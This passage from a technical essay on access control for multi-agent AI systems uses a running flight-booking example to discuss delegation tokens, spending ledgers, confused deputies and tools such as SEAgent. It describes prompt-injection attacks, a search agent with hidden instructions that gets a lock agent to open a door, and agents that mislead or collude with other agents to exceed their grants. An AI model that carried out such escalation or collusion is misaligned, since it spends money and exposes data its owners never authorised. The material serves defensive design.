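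Wrong labels are more serious, because the ceiling depends on them. Someone at the company might label free and busy times as not sensitive. The original grant would then have only U and X, and the issuer would allow it. A stricter reviewer could apply Meta's wording, which covers sensitive systems as well as private data, and count the company's booking account as S. The travel agent would then have all three properties even without the calendar. Meta would still allow the booking with human approval, so the employee should confirm the exact flight and price before the agent books it.

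*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* suggests having a language model propose the labels and a program check them against each tool's declared permissions and, where possible, its source code. An imported agent's supplier could mislead this model, as it could Progent's, so the company should check the important labels itself. The ceiling and the budget also cover only the credentials the issuer has issued, so they don't limit what the travel agent does with any forgotten password or unguarded tool it can reach.

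An attacker can also use up a budget on purpose. In the simulated attack, the agent emptied its budget about 18 minutes after its first request. If the travel agent's budget were emptied and the issuer required enough for ten minutes, as in the simulation, the agent would need to build up 120 units before it could hold search and booking together again. At 5 units a minute, that takes 24 minutes. This is an inconvenience for one traveller but could be a serious problem if many agents share a budget. The owner can approve extra units, but if an attacker causes enough interruptions, the owner may stop reading the requests and approve them anyway.

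Even a well-protected budget limits only an agent's exposure, not the harm it can do. A ten-second booking uses 2 of the travel agent's 600 units, whether or not it is the right flight. Disclosing information can be just as quick. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa therefore recommend forbidding irreversible actions or requiring approval each time. For purchases, the company can also deduct the possible loss on each booking from a separate budget, as Mohammadi and Bindschaedler do, and have the payments agent refuse anything above $800.

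## Passing authority from one agent to another

The company has decided that the travel agent may search for flights and book one to Lisbon for at most $800. The orchestrator still has to hand over that authority in a form the booking service will accept, and the travel agent might pass part of it to its own agents. The booking service acts last and has no record of the employee's request, so it can check only the credential that arrives with the call.

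An agent acting for someone else can use that person's own credential, receive only the permissions that the person and the agent both have, or get a new and narrower credential. The company's choice among these determines what the booking service can check.

| Method | What the booking service can verify | What it can't verify |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sharing the employee's credential | That the credential is valid and belongs to the employee | Whether the employee or an agent made the call, and for which task |
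| Intersecting permissions | Which employee and agents are involved, and that all of them may book flights | The limits of this task, unless someone adds them separately |
| Issuing a narrower credential | That the booking fits every limit in the credential, and that nobody has removed one | Whether the employee wants this flight, and what other agents have spent |

### Sharing a credential or intersecting permissions

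Sharing is the easiest method, because the company only has to pass on a token it already has. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, calls this impersonation and objects that the service's logs then don't show whether the agent or the user acted. Sharing also gives the agent far more authority than it needs. The software company Red Hat points out that an attacker who takes over the agent can do everything the user's token allows. If the travel agent passed the token to three other agents, all of them would look like the employee to the service.

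Red Hat built a demonstration of the alternative, in which a central policy engine calculates:

effective permissions = user's permissions ∩ agent's permissions

In the demonstration, Bob is allowed to read finance and administration documents, and a summarising agent is allowed to read finance and engineering documents. When Bob uses the agent, it can read only the finance documents and those open to everyone. Bob can open three of the five test documents himself but only two through the agent. Another agent is allowed to read documents from every department, but it can't show Bob the personnel files because Bob isn't allowed to see them.

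The engine applies the same rule along a chain of agents. Suppose Alice, who may read engineering and finance documents, uses the summarising agent, which then asks a reviewing agent for a second opinion. The reviewing agent may read engineering and administration documents, so engineering documents are the only ones all three may read. The engine refuses any agent's request that is not made on behalf of a user.

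Intersection is a good defence against confused deputies, since an agent acting for a user can't use any authority that the user lacks. But it works with standing permissions, which usually aren't specific to the current task. If the employee may spend $3,000 on travel and the travel agent may book tickets for up to $5,000, the intersection is $3,000. The $800 limit for the current task has to be set separately.

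### Adding limits to a macaroon

A credential can include limits on the authority it grants. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a credential that any holder can narrow without contacting the service that issued it. A macaroon consists of an identifier, a list of conditions called caveats, and one signature.

A macaroon's signature comes from HMAC, a function that turns a key and a message into a short code. Nobody can produce the right code without the key or work out the key from the code. In a macaroon, each code becomes the key for the next one.

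Suppose the booking service has a secret root key K and issues the company a macaroon for its account:

1. The service calculates s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier) and gives the company the identifier and s₀.
2. The orchestrator adds a caveat and calculates s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "destination = Lisbon").
3. It adds another and calculates s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "total price ≤ $800").
4. It gives the travel agent the identifier, the two caveats and s₂, but keeps s₀ and s₁.
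5. When the travel agent tries to book, the service starts from K, recalculates the chain and compares the result with s₂. It then checks the booking against both caveats.

The travel agent can add a third caveat because it has s₂, the key for doing so. To remove the price limit, it would have to present s₁, which it never received and can't calculate from s₂. Adding "total price ≤ $5,000" wouldn't raise the limit, because the booking has to satisfy every caveat.

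A caveat can also require proof from a third party, which suits the company's rule that the employee must choose the fare first. The orchestrator creates a new key and puts two encrypted copies of it in the caveat, one for the company's approval service and one for the booking service. Once the employee confirms, the approval service uses its copy to make a second macaroon, which might expire within minutes. The travel agent must bind this macaroon to the original so that a dishonest recipient can't reuse it elsewhere. It then sends both to the booking service, which uses its own copy of the key to check the proof. The two services need no agreement with each other.

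The main weakness of macaroons is that checking one requires the root key, and anyone with that key can create a macaroon with any authority. Clever Cloud's *Biscuit, the foundation for your authorization systems* (2021) raises this problem for systems in which a request passes through many services. Birgisson and colleagues acknowledge it and outline a variant that uses public keys. The problem matters little for the Lisbon booking if only the service that issued the macaroon checks it, but if an airline, a hotel and a payment service all had to check the same credential, each of them could forge it.

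### Signed blocks in Biscuit

Biscuit uses key pairs instead of a shared secret. Anyone with a public key can check signatures made with the matching private key. The issuer signs a first block containing the original permissions, together with the public key from a new pair, and sends the new private key with the token.

The holder narrows the token by writing a block of further checks and generating a new key pair. It signs the new block and the new public key with the private key it received, then passes on the token with only the new private key. A project proposal reproduced in RustRepo's *Biscuit is an authentication and authorization token for microservices architectures* describes the result as a chain of signatures, in which each block signs the next block's public key. A recipient can't remove the last block because it lacks the private key that went with the shorter token. A holder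 can also seal the token against further additions by signing all of it with the last private key and then removing that key.

An airline, a hotel and a payment service could all verify a Biscuit token with the issuer's public key, but none could forge one. Each check in a token is a small logical query, so the token can limit the tools, the amount or the time. The Eclipse Foundation hosts the project, which has versions in Rust, Java, Python and other languages, so a company doesn't have to write the cryptography itself.

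Macaroons and Biscuit both prevent a recipient from getting more authority than the giver has, but they let the giver pass on all of it. The orchestrator could pass on its macaroon without adding any caveats, either by mistake or because it followed instructions on a malicious web page, and the booking service would accept it. The company should therefore have ordinary code add the Lisbon and $800 limits before the orchestrator's model can use the credential.

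### Why narrowing in OAuth needs the authorisation server

Most online services already use OAuth, in which a central authorisation server issues the tokens. *RFC 8693*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines a standard way to exchange one token for another. To pass only part of its authority to the travel agent, the orchestrator asks the authorisation server to exchange its token for a narrower one.

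The orchestrator can't narrow the token on its own because the server has signed the whole text. If the orchestrator changed the price limit from $5,000 to $800, the signature would no longer match, and only the server has the key to make a new one. A macaroon avoids this problem because its signature doubles as the key for adding a caveat.

According to South, going through the server keeps policy in one place and makes tokens easier to withdraw, but adds a delay at each step. The delay probably matters little when every agent belongs to the company. Prakash (2026), whose paper *AIP* presents a competing protocol, agrees that OAuth is the better choice for people using services within one organisation.

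A token from an exchange can record the agents it has passed through, although Prakash also objects that it does not. Red Hat's demonstration follows the same standard and nests the name of each earlier participant inside the token. The need for a server in every organisation is a better objection. If the travel agent starts sub-agents on its supplier's machines, it has to go back to the company's server for each one or let them share a token. A cautious host might prefer a separate request for each sub-agent, because it would learn about every hand-over.

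### Designs made for agents

Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) uses Biscuit for chains of agents and adds a way to identify the agents, which Biscuit lacks. The first block names the person or system that started the task and sets the allowed tools, a budget, an expiry time and a maximum number of delegations, which is three by default. Each later block names the delegator and the recipient, narrows the authority and gives a reason. In one example, an orchestrator has a $5 budget and may search and send mail. It gives a research agent permission to search with a $1 budget.

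When the work is done, the last agent can add a block with the cost and a fingerprint of the result. Unless another party also signs this block, it proves only who made the report, so the travel agent could sign a false one.

Prakash tested AIP with 600 attacks, 100 each of six kinds, and it rejected them all. The attacks included using a tool outside the grant, presenting an expired token and altering a token's text. An ordinary signed token stopped four of the six kinds but did not stop agents from delegating too many times or delegating without a reason. That comparison favours AIP somewhat, because AIP introduced the rules against both. The rule about reasons is easy to satisfy, since an agent can write anything as its reason. The 100 repetitions add little, because a signature check should produce the same result every time.

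AIP added little overhead. Checking a chain of five delegations took less than 0.75 milliseconds, and each delegation added 340–380 bytes to the token. In a test with two agents running Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, AIP took 2.35 milliseconds of the total of about 2.7 seconds, and the model took nearly all the rest. Prakash ran everything on one machine, so these figures leave out network delays between organisations.

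Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AgentCap*, issue a short-lived token for each approved action. If a denotes the action, r the resource, b the number of calls, e the expiry time and d the number of further delegations allowed, a recipient's token has to satisfy:

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

The action and the resource have to stay the same when a token is passed on, so an orchestrator with a token for booking flights can't narrow it to flights to Lisbon. The policy has to specify Lisbon when it issues the first token. The budget counts calls, not dollars, so a budget of one would stop a second booking, but the price limit would need a separate check.

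On AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark used to test Progent, AgentCap reduced the attack success rate from 45.6% to 5.1% with GPT-4o and from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4. When Suresh and Gao ran Progent with GPT-4o, it completed 68% of tasks without an attack, compared with 78% for AgentCap. Progent's designers had reported a better result for their system. But these figures mostly reflect checks on individual calls, such as whether a payee's name came from a trusted source. The evidence on delegation is more limited. AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to expand delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session. Suresh and Gao leave delegation between independently run agents to future work, so a company can't yet rely on AgentCap for a travel agent that runs on its supplier's servers.

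A design called cA2A adds narrowing credentials to A2A. According to Wei and Xiong, its technical report describes checking 5,400 generated delegation chains and rejecting steps that an attacker had replayed within a chain or spliced in from another. Generated chains are a good way to find programming errors, but they don't show how the design would work between real companies.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposed delegation capability tokens. Prakash describes the tokens as an application of macaroons to agents, but the proposal included no protocol or implementation.

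| Design | What each delegation can narrow | Delegation tests | Measured cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIP | Tools, budget, expiry and further delegations | 600 attacks of six kinds, all rejected | Under 0.75 ms for five delegations |
| AgentCap | Number of calls, expiry and further delegations | Nine attempts to expand or reuse authority, all rejected | About 0.15 ms for a three-level chain |
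| cA2A | Authority passed over A2A | 5,400 generated chains | About 0.22 ms per hop |
| Delegation capability tokens | Whatever a macaroon's caveats can express | None | None |

Even the slowest of these checks takes far less time than a language model takes to write a sentence, so saving time is a poor reason to share the employee's credential.

### Why delegation can't add authority

These designs all rely on the same principle, which Wei and Xiong state precisely in their model of access control. A grant G has four parts that matter for delegation:

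- **C**, the effects it allows, such as spending up to $800 on a flight to Lisbon
- **O**, the obligations that come first, such as the employee's choice of a fare
- **X**, the rules about which sources may fill in details, such as the traveller's name
- **Δ**, the conditions under which it is valid, such as an expiry time

A grant G′ is at most as strong as G, written G′ ≤ G, if all of the following hold:

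C′ ⊆ C, O ⊆ O′, X ⊆ X′, Δ′ ⇒ Δ

The recipient may do only what the giver may do, must meet every obligation and rule that the giver must meet, and can act only when the giver's grant would also be valid. If the orchestrator's grant expires at 6 pm, the orchestrator could give the travel agent the same grant until 5 pm. It couldn't drop the requirement to let the employee choose the fare, even in exchange for a lower price limit, because O′ would then lack an obligation in O.

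Wei and Xiong prove that no chain of such delegations can add authority. Call the original grant G₀. It is at most as strong as itself. Now suppose that some grant Gₙ in the chain is at most as strong as G₀, and its holder passes on Gₙ₊₁ ≤ Gₙ. For the effects, this means:

Cₙ₊₁ ⊆ Cₙ ⊆ C₀

The same reasoning applies to the other three parts, so Gₙ₊₁ ≤ G₀. By induction, this holds for every grant in the chain. If an enforcement point checks each action against the grant that comes with it, no agent can cause an effect outside C₀, even if the agent is dishonest or follows instructions from a web page.

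The proof is short because it assumes most of what it needs, including that the credential contains the actual limits. If the travel agent's token contains only a general scope such as "bookings", the $800 limit exists only in the orchestrator's instructions.

An enforcement point also has to check every action. Otherwise, if the travel agent finds a company card number saved in a booking profile, it can pay without presenting any grant.

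The checker must be able to interpret the limits. A service can't enforce a limit on the total price if it can't determine whether a price includes baggage fees. The checker also needs information about what a call will do. An effect contract provides this in a signed statement of every effect the call could have.

### Two limits of $800

Even if all these assumptions hold, the company can lose more than $800. Suppose the travel agent starts two sub-agents, one for each flight site, and gives each its authority to book one flight for at most $800. Neither sub-grant is stronger than the original, but if both sub-agents book a flight, the company buys two tickets and can spend $1,600.

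The proof doesn't rule this out because it compares each grant only with the ones above it in the chain. The tokens can't prevent it either, because they are files that an agent can copy, and using one copy doesn't change the others. AIP's budgets have the same gap. Prakash describes them as a ceiling for each token, not a running balance, and leaves tracking the total to the surrounding software. The travel agent could divide the money in advance, but with $400 each, neither sub-agent could buy a $700 ticket.

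Wei and Xiong close the gap with a shared ledger, which keeps one balance for the whole task. Each booking goes through these steps:

1. The enforcement point sends the ledger the price and a key that identifies this purchase.
2. As in the irreversibility budget described earlier, the ledger adds the price to the money already reserved or spent. If the total fits within the budget, it reserves the price.
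3. The enforcement point sends the booking to the airline only after the ledger has made the reservation.
4. If the booking succeeds, the ledger records the money as spent. If it fails, the ledger releases the money.

The check and the reservation have to be atomic, meaning that no other request can come between them. Otherwise, both sub-agents could check at the same moment, see that no money had been spent, and go ahead. If the step is atomic, one reserves $760 and the other's request for $740 fails because the total would be $1,500. The total reserved and spent starts within the $800 budget and no step can take it over, so it stays within budget however many sub-agents there are.

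If the airline's reply doesn't arrive and the agent tries again, it reuses the same purchase key so that the ledger doesn't count the purchase twice. An airline that recognises these keys won't issue a second ticket. With other airlines, the company needs a way to check whether the first booking went through. Until it finds out, the ledger counts the money as spent, which may leave the employee waiting for a flight but is better than paying for two.

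The ledger enforces a budget only within each task, so an agent that splits one goal into ten tasks gets ten budgets of $800, or $8,000 in total. Wei and Xiong therefore add a rolling budget for each person that covers all of that person's tasks.

A ledger takes away some of the convenience of macaroons and Biscuit, because the enforcement point has to contact the ledger before every purchase and refuse the purchase if the ledger is unreachable. Searches spend no money, so they can continue without it. The company already sends all its payments through the payments agent, so that agent is the obvious place to consult the ledger. This works only if the travel agent has no other way to charge the company, such as a supplier account that the company settles each month.

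### Limits that another organisation has no term for

A limit can also be lost when a grant is translated into terms the service understands. Within the company, the grant might allow one flight to Lisbon for at most $800 including fees, after the employee has chosen the fare. Suppose the airline's system has terms for the route and the base fare but none for total fees or the employee's choice. Whoever connects the two systems will probably translate what they can and leave out the rest. The airline would then accept a $790 fare that the agent chose, plus $60 in baggage fees.

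Wei and Xiong describe this as a property of translation. Let R be the set of effects that the original limits allow, and let τ(R) be the set that the translated limits allow. In their model, a connection that finds no term for an allowed action refuses the translation, but a restriction without a term simply disappears. Removing a restriction can never reduce what an agent may do, so:

R ⊆ τ(R)

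The two sets are equal only if every restriction that makes a difference carries over. Both systems may check every call correctly and still permit something the company ruled out.

Macaroons are safer in this respect if they reach the service intact. Birgisson and colleagues define a procedure in which the service refuses a request unless it can confirm every caveat, so a caveat it doesn't understand blocks the booking. AIP likewise requires a service to reject a token whose rules are too complex for it to process. An unfamiliar limit then makes the booking fail, which somebody will notice.

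The danger is greater when a gateway replaces the original credential with a local one. South recommends gateways as a bridge to older systems, where they can exchange a detailed agent token for the simple key those systems expect. The simple key has none of the token's limits, so the gateway itself has to enforce them on every call and keep the key from the travel agent.

Tokens don't always identify the user and the agent in the same fields. South puts the user in `sub` and the agent in `act`, while Red Hat's sample tokens do the reverse. A service that expected one arrangement and received the other would mistake the agent for the user. In the draft standard *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) notes that existing specifications provide the `act` field but no consistent way to use it across different kinds of token.

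Wei and Xiong suggest that every message between organisations carry at least four things:

- a label that shows how the recipient may use the data
- a fingerprint of the limits, so that the recipient can detect a missing one
- the version of the grant, so that an old one stops working after a change
- a sequence number, so that nobody can send the same message again

Neither MCP nor A2A has standard fields for these labels. If only one side supports them, Wei and Xiong want the recipient to treat unlabelled data as if it carried the strictest label that could apply.

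Payments may get a common vocabulary sooner. South describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which the user signs a general instruction and then signs an approval for a specific purchase. For purchases authorised in advance, the agent can create the approval itself if the purchase meets the conditions in the instruction. An airline that supported the protocol could check that the employee had approved this flight at this price.

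If the airline doesn't support it, the company has to apply the missing limits before anything leaves its own systems. For the price limit, the payments agent has to include baggage fees in the total it checks.

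## What agents can do together that none may do alone

The travel agent can't read mail, and its grant limits it to one ticket for at most $800. But it works alongside a mail agent that can read the company's mail and a payments agent that can pay up to $5,000. If the travel agent can send messages to both, it may get them to do what its own grant forbids. It could tell the payments agent that the fare has risen to $2,300, or ask the mail agent for the employee's loyalty number and receive private mail along with it.

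In these cases, one agent misleads another that has more authority, which makes the second a confused deputy. Agents can also collude by pooling permissions that the host never meant to combine. Both problems existed before AI agents.

### Confused deputies

In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. One of its compilers had permission to write in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The compiler had permission to write there, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

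According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's, and could not state which one it was using. The company added a way to choose between them, but some programs needed more than two sources of authority. Hardy preferred capabilities, the unforgeable tickets described earlier. The user would give the compiler a ticket for the output file, and the compiler would use that ticket instead of its own authority.

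*Permission Re-Delegation*, by Felt, Wang and colleagues, reports the same flaw on Android phones. The Settings app turned Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and location tracking on or off when it received certain messages. These messages were meant to come from its own buttons, but it accepted them from any app, including apps without permission to change those settings. The researchers built attacks on 15 such flaws in 5 of the phone's 16 preinstalled core apps. Of the 872 apps they surveyed, 37% held significant permissions and accepted messages from other apps in a way that put them at risk.

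AI agents are probably easier to confuse than either program. The compiler accepted a file name and the Settings app accepted a few fixed messages, but an agent takes almost any text as input. Reid and colleagues point out that developers generally don't train models to question the authority behind a prompt, so an agent tends to treat a request from another agent as approved.

Common software for building agents doesn't prevent this by default because, as the audit described earlier found, it doesn't check individual calls. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) found the same gap in three frameworks. They ran a scripted agent outside its task in LangGraph and inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen. They also examined MCP's authorisation rules, which tie each token to one server. This limits the use of stolen tokens, but the rules don't narrow authority when one agent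 delegates to another. Both authors work for VotalAI, which sells access control for agents, but the frameworks are public, so others can check the finding.

### Pooled permissions

Two agents can collude by combining their permissions, without either having to mislead the other. *Towards Taming Privilege-Escalation Attacks on Android* (Bugiel, Davi and colleagues, 2012) describes Soundcomber, an attack that uses two phone apps. One has permission to record sound and monitor calls, and the other has internet access. Together, they can pick up a credit card number that the user speaks during a call and send it to an attacker, even though the user approved each app's permissions only separately.

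The company could face the same risk if it imported a second agent from the travel agent's supplier. Suppose this agent processes expenses and can read receipts but can't contact anyone outside the company. It could copy the receipts into a folder that the travel agent reads, and the travel agent could put their contents into a flight search. Each agent would satisfy the Rule of Two on its own, but the pair would have all three risky properties.

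A host can catch a confused deputy by checking whether whoever requested an action has the authority to do it. This doesn't work for collusion, because each agent uses only permissions it has, so the host has to track where information goes instead.

Bugiel and colleagues built a monitor that does this on Android. It keeps a graph of the apps on a phone, the files and network connections they use, and the links between them. When an app tries to open a new link, the monitor checks whether the link could complete a forbidden path. The monitor covers files and local network connections as well as messages, because colluding apps can communicate through any of them. It detected all the published attacks the researchers tried, including Soundcomber. The researchers warn that coarse rules block legitimate communication, while rules written for particular attacks miss others.

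### Actions the request doesn't need

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, bring prompt injection, untrusted agents and confused deputies under one definition of privilege escalation. Let T(q) be the smallest set of actions that fulfils a user's request q. An agent escalates its privileges if it takes any action τ for which:

τ ∉ T(q)

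Actions include tool calls and messages to other agents, along with their arguments. This makes the definition stricter than a permission check. The payments agent may pay up to $5,000, but a $2,300 payment is still an escalation if the employee asked for a flight under $800. The travel agent's message asking for the payment is also an escalation, even if the payments agent refuses.

As with the minimal grant, nobody has the full list when the agents start work, so Ji and colleagues leave T(q) to an oracle, an imaginary judge that is always right. Siu, He and colleagues (2026) face the same problem in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*. They argue that whether an action is a violation depends on who asked for it and why. For example, deleting a file may be routine cleaning or sabotage. To tell which, a host would have to determine which of the texts an agent has read led to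 the action, and it can only infer this from the behaviour of a neural network. Siu and colleagues also use oracles to specify what a perfect check would need, so any real defence is an approximation.

Ji and colleagues demonstrated a confused deputy on AIOS-AutoGen, a framework in which an agent can broadcast messages to all the others. In their scenario, a trusted agent controls the door lock in a user's home. The user then installs a web browsing package from an outside source. The package includes a search agent with hidden instructions to request that the door be opened before each search. When the user searches for something, the search agent broadcasts this request, and the lock agent opens the door.

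The search agent never had access to the lock. It doesn't need to be malicious, since an instruction injected into a web page can make a benign search agent send the same request. The researchers also carried out such attacks on a framework where agents message each other individually, so the problem isn't limited to broadcasts.

### How SEAgent follows a request

Their defence, SEAgent, uses rules about where information comes from and which tools it may influence. The checks run outside the agents' models:

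1. Before the system runs, someone labels each agent, tool and database. An agent is either "trusted" or "unfiltered", which means that nobody has verified it. A tool's labels describe what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the operation is, and how private and trustworthy its results are. Databases have labels for privacy and trustworthiness.
2. When a user makes a request, SEAgent starts a graph with the user and the first agent. It adds an arrow for each message, tool call, tool result and database lookup.
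3. Before a tool runs, SEAgent compares the paths in the graph with its rules. Each rule consists of a path, some conditions on the labels and a response.
4. SEAgent tries the most specific rules first and applies the first one that matches. It then blocks the call, asks the user or allows the call. If no rule matches, it allows the call.
5. If SEAgent asks, the user sees the path and a short explanation of the risk. The user can refuse, allow the call once or always allow that pattern.
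6. After the request, SEAgent clears the graph and the agents' contexts. For the next request, a memory component retrieves relevant entries from earlier work and restores the paths that led to them.

One SEAgent rule blocks every path from an unfiltered agent to a tool with more than low sensitivity, no matter how many agents are in between. In the door-lock case, the path runs from the search agent through the lock agent to the lock, so SEAgent blocks the call and warns the user.

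The same rule would stop the travel agent from obtaining a $2,300 payment. It would also stop a $700 payment for the flight the employee chose, because the rule depends on the path, not the amount. The company could write a more specific rule that requires the employee's approval for payments on this path. But if the employee chose "always allow", the exception would apply to the path, so it might also cover a $5,000 payment the following week. SEAgent's rules can check a tool's arguments against a text pattern, which suits web addresses better than price limits.

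Allowing every call that no rule covers violates the principle of fail-safe defaults and leaves the host exposed to any path its rule writers didn't think of. Shared files are one such path. SEAgent's graph treats each tool call as a separate point, so if the expenses agent writes a file to a shared folder and the travel agent reads it, no arrow connects the two agents. To block this path, the company would have to label the tool that reads the folder as a source of private data and write a rule to keep such data out of flight searches.

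### What SEAgent's tests covered

Ji and colleagues compared SEAgent with an undefended agent and with IsolateGPT, an earlier system that gives each tool its own isolated model. In IsolateGPT, a central model plans the work, and the system flags tool calls outside the plan. The researchers used attacks from AgentDojo and from InjecAgent, another benchmark of injected instructions, which they extended with attacks hidden in a database that the agent consults. To measure usefulness, they rewrote ordinary tasks from a third benchmark, API-Bank, as single requests and ran them.

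| Measure | No defence | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Successful attacks, AgentDojo | 39.14% | 0.82% | 0% |
| Successful attacks, InjecAgent | 7–46% | 0% | 0% |
| Successful attacks, poisoned database | 50–80% | 43–55% through the central model, 3–6% through a tool's model | 0% |
| Correct tool calls, one-tool tasks | 70.33% | 53.95% | 74.73% |
| Correct tool calls, two-tool tasks | 79.27% | 37.32% | 71.34% |
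| Correct tool calls, three or more tools | 63.43% | 37.25% | 67.91% |
| False alarms, by number of tools | None possible | 5.26%, 18.31%, 5.88% | 0%, 0%, 5.13% |

SEAgent's zero attack success rates came from its rules, not from the models. On InjecAgent, the rules triggered about as often as attacks succeeded against the undefended agent, so the models were still attempting the harmful calls. The zeros are also less surprising because most of the attacks use outside text to cause a sensitive tool call or send private data out by email, and the rules forbid exactly those paths. The researchers had also checked the labels by hand, which matters because a rule might not apply at all if a label is wrong.

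SEAgent was clearly more useful than IsolateGPT, which also took two to four times as long as the undefended agent. SEAgent raised false alarms on only two tasks, in which an agent consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, which would remove these false alarms but also let anyone who can edit an article try to steer the agent.

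These figures come from the main comparison, in which SEAgent's memory component was off. With the component on, SEAgent made correct calls 68.29% of the time on the original version of API-Bank, compared with 72.97% for the undefended agent. On two-tool tasks, SEAgent's rate was 50%, compared with 74.39%.

There is much less evidence on multi-agent systems. Ji and colleagues found no large benchmark for confused deputies, so they tested SEAgent against that problem only on the door-lock case. They also ran it on simulated travel tasks with nine agents and mortgage tasks with five, where it met about as many of the users' goals as a system without it, or more. But a language model simulated the tools, so the researchers didn't apply the labels or enforce the rules. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often the rules would block legitimate cooperation between agents, which is probably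 what the company would most want to know.

SEAgent also assumes that all tools come from a trusted source, that attackers can't tamper with agents while they run, and that agents exceed their task only when hostile input prompts them to. The assumption about tools is a problem for imported agents, which often bring their supplier's tools with them. If the travel agent's fare-search tool secretly recorded passport numbers, SEAgent could judge the tool only by its labels. If the travel agent ran on its supplier's servers, SEAgent couldn't monitor its tool calls at all. It could still monitor the agent's messages to the company's own agents and apply the rule for unfiltered agents to those messages.

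### Finding dangerous combinations before deployment

SEAgent needs a running system, but a host can look for dangerous paths earlier by comparing the permissions it plans to give its agents. Parisel's *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* describes a method for this. Under "least autonomy", the host limits what each agent could do through other agents as well as what it may do directly.

The method arranges the company's resources in a tree, with the whole company at level 0, departments at level 1 and teams at level 2. It then calculates a "blast radius" for any two actions a and b on different resources:

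d(a, b) = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the level of the smallest part of the company that contains both resources. F is a multiplier from 1 to 2 that depends on the more sensitive resource. For example, F is 1.5 for an approval queue whose confidentiality and integrity both matter.

Suppose the company has one such queue for travel requests in its staff services department and two for payments in its finance department.

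| Resources | Smallest part that contains both | Blast radius | With a threshold of 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Travel queue and a payment queue | Whole company, D = 0 | 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 | Flagged |
| Two payment queues | Finance, D = 1 | 0.125 × 1.5 = 0.1875 | Not flagged |

The host next draws a graph of which agents can influence which others. It considers linking two agents if they can exchange messages or if one writes to a resource the other reads, such as a shared folder. It keeps the link if the largest blast radius among their relevant actions is at least the threshold. Messages create links in both directions, because even the answer to a harmless question can contain an instruction.

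An agent's effective autonomy is everything it may do, plus everything that the agents it can reach through these links may do. If the travel agent can message the payments agent, and the largest blast radius between their actions is 0.75, its effective autonomy includes payments of up to $5,000. The host sets a limit on how large a blast radius any agent's effective autonomy may contain, and it has to approve every link explicitly. It also checks the graph for any of these patterns:

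- An agent that approves access can influence the agent that will use it.
- An agent that wants access can influence the agent that approves it.
- A chain of links connects two areas that the company wants to keep separate.

Parisel works through an invented company with ten agents. One writes evidence to a review queue, and another reads the queue and decides whether to release something to the first. Each agent's effective autonomy is within the limit, so neither looks dangerous alone, but the first can influence the decision on its own request.

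All of this measures possible exposure. A link means one agent could influence another, not that it has or that the other would comply. The paper doesn't report a field test, so there is no evidence yet on how many of the method's warnings would be worth a reviewer's time. The company would have to supply the tree, the sensitivity labels and a list of which approvals control which resources, and keep them up to date.

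A more specific weakness is that the formula always gives distance more weight than sensitivity. Two of the most sensitive resources in one department score at most 0.125 × 2 = 0.25, while two ordinary resources in different departments score at least 0.5. Suppose one finance agent can add payees and another can pay them, a classic opportunity for fraud. If the largest blast radius between their actions is 0.1875, a threshold of 0.2 excludes the link, and the collusion checks never consider the pair. A lower threshold would include it, along with many harmless pairs. Parisel also acknowledges that two actions on the same resource score zero, even if one reads it and the other deletes it. A company that uses this method should therefore list the dangerous pairs within each department by hand.

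### What the remedies cost

Once the company has found a dangerous combination, it can split the task between independent parties, restrict who may message whom, or make the receiving agent act with the requester's authority. All of these make the system less useful in some way.

| Remedy | For the Lisbon flight | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separation of duties | The travel agent proposes a fare, and the employee approves it | Delays and more decisions for people |
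| Message restrictions | The travel agent can contact only the orchestrator, through a form | Less room to deal with unexpected problems |
| Requester's authority | The payments agent can't use its own $5,000 limit for someone else's request | Requesters need permissions they would not otherwise have |

Separation of duties means that no single party can complete a sensitive transaction. It works only if the parties are independent, and two AI agents may not be. If the approving agent reads the travel agent's explanation of why the fare is so high, the travel agent can influence the decision. The two may also make the same mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 language models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. For the Lisbon flight, the company already relies on the employee to choose the fare. A person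 takes longer, and the fare may change in the meantime, so the company may want to reserve human approval for actions it can't easily undo.

The company can also allow the travel agent to message only the orchestrator. This protects the mail and payments agents from direct requests, but it makes the orchestrator the most likely confused deputy. The travel agent should therefore reply only through fixed fields, as described earlier.

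This kind of form also prevents honest mistakes. Reid and colleagues describe an assistant that passes on a travel request in ordinary prose without mentioning the departure airport. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive at head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong city. With a form, it would see that the airport field was empty and ask.

But a form has no place for information its designers didn't expect. If the only available flight requires an overnight stop, the travel agent may have no way to explain this. IsolateGPT's results suggest that strict isolation can hurt performance, since its rate of correct tool calls on two-tool tasks was less than half that of the undefended agent. IsolateGPT isolates tools, not whole agents, so the company might see a smaller drop in performance.

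When one agent handles another's request, a system can limit it to the permissions both agents have, as described earlier for users and agents. Felt and colleagues built this into Android. When an app receives a request from a less privileged app, the phone reduces the receiving app's permissions. The phone normally starts a separate copy of the app with the reduced permissions, to avoid disturbing the user. This stopped all the attacks they had found in the phone's own apps.

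The drawback is that requesters need more permissions. Felt and colleagues give the example of Beer Cloud, an app that finds bars serving a particular beer and uses a separate barcode scanner to identify the bottle. Under their rule, Beer Cloud would need permission to use the camera, even though it only needs the scanner's answer. Likewise, the travel agent would need permission to pay before the payments agent could pay on its behalf, and the company had good reason to remove that permission.

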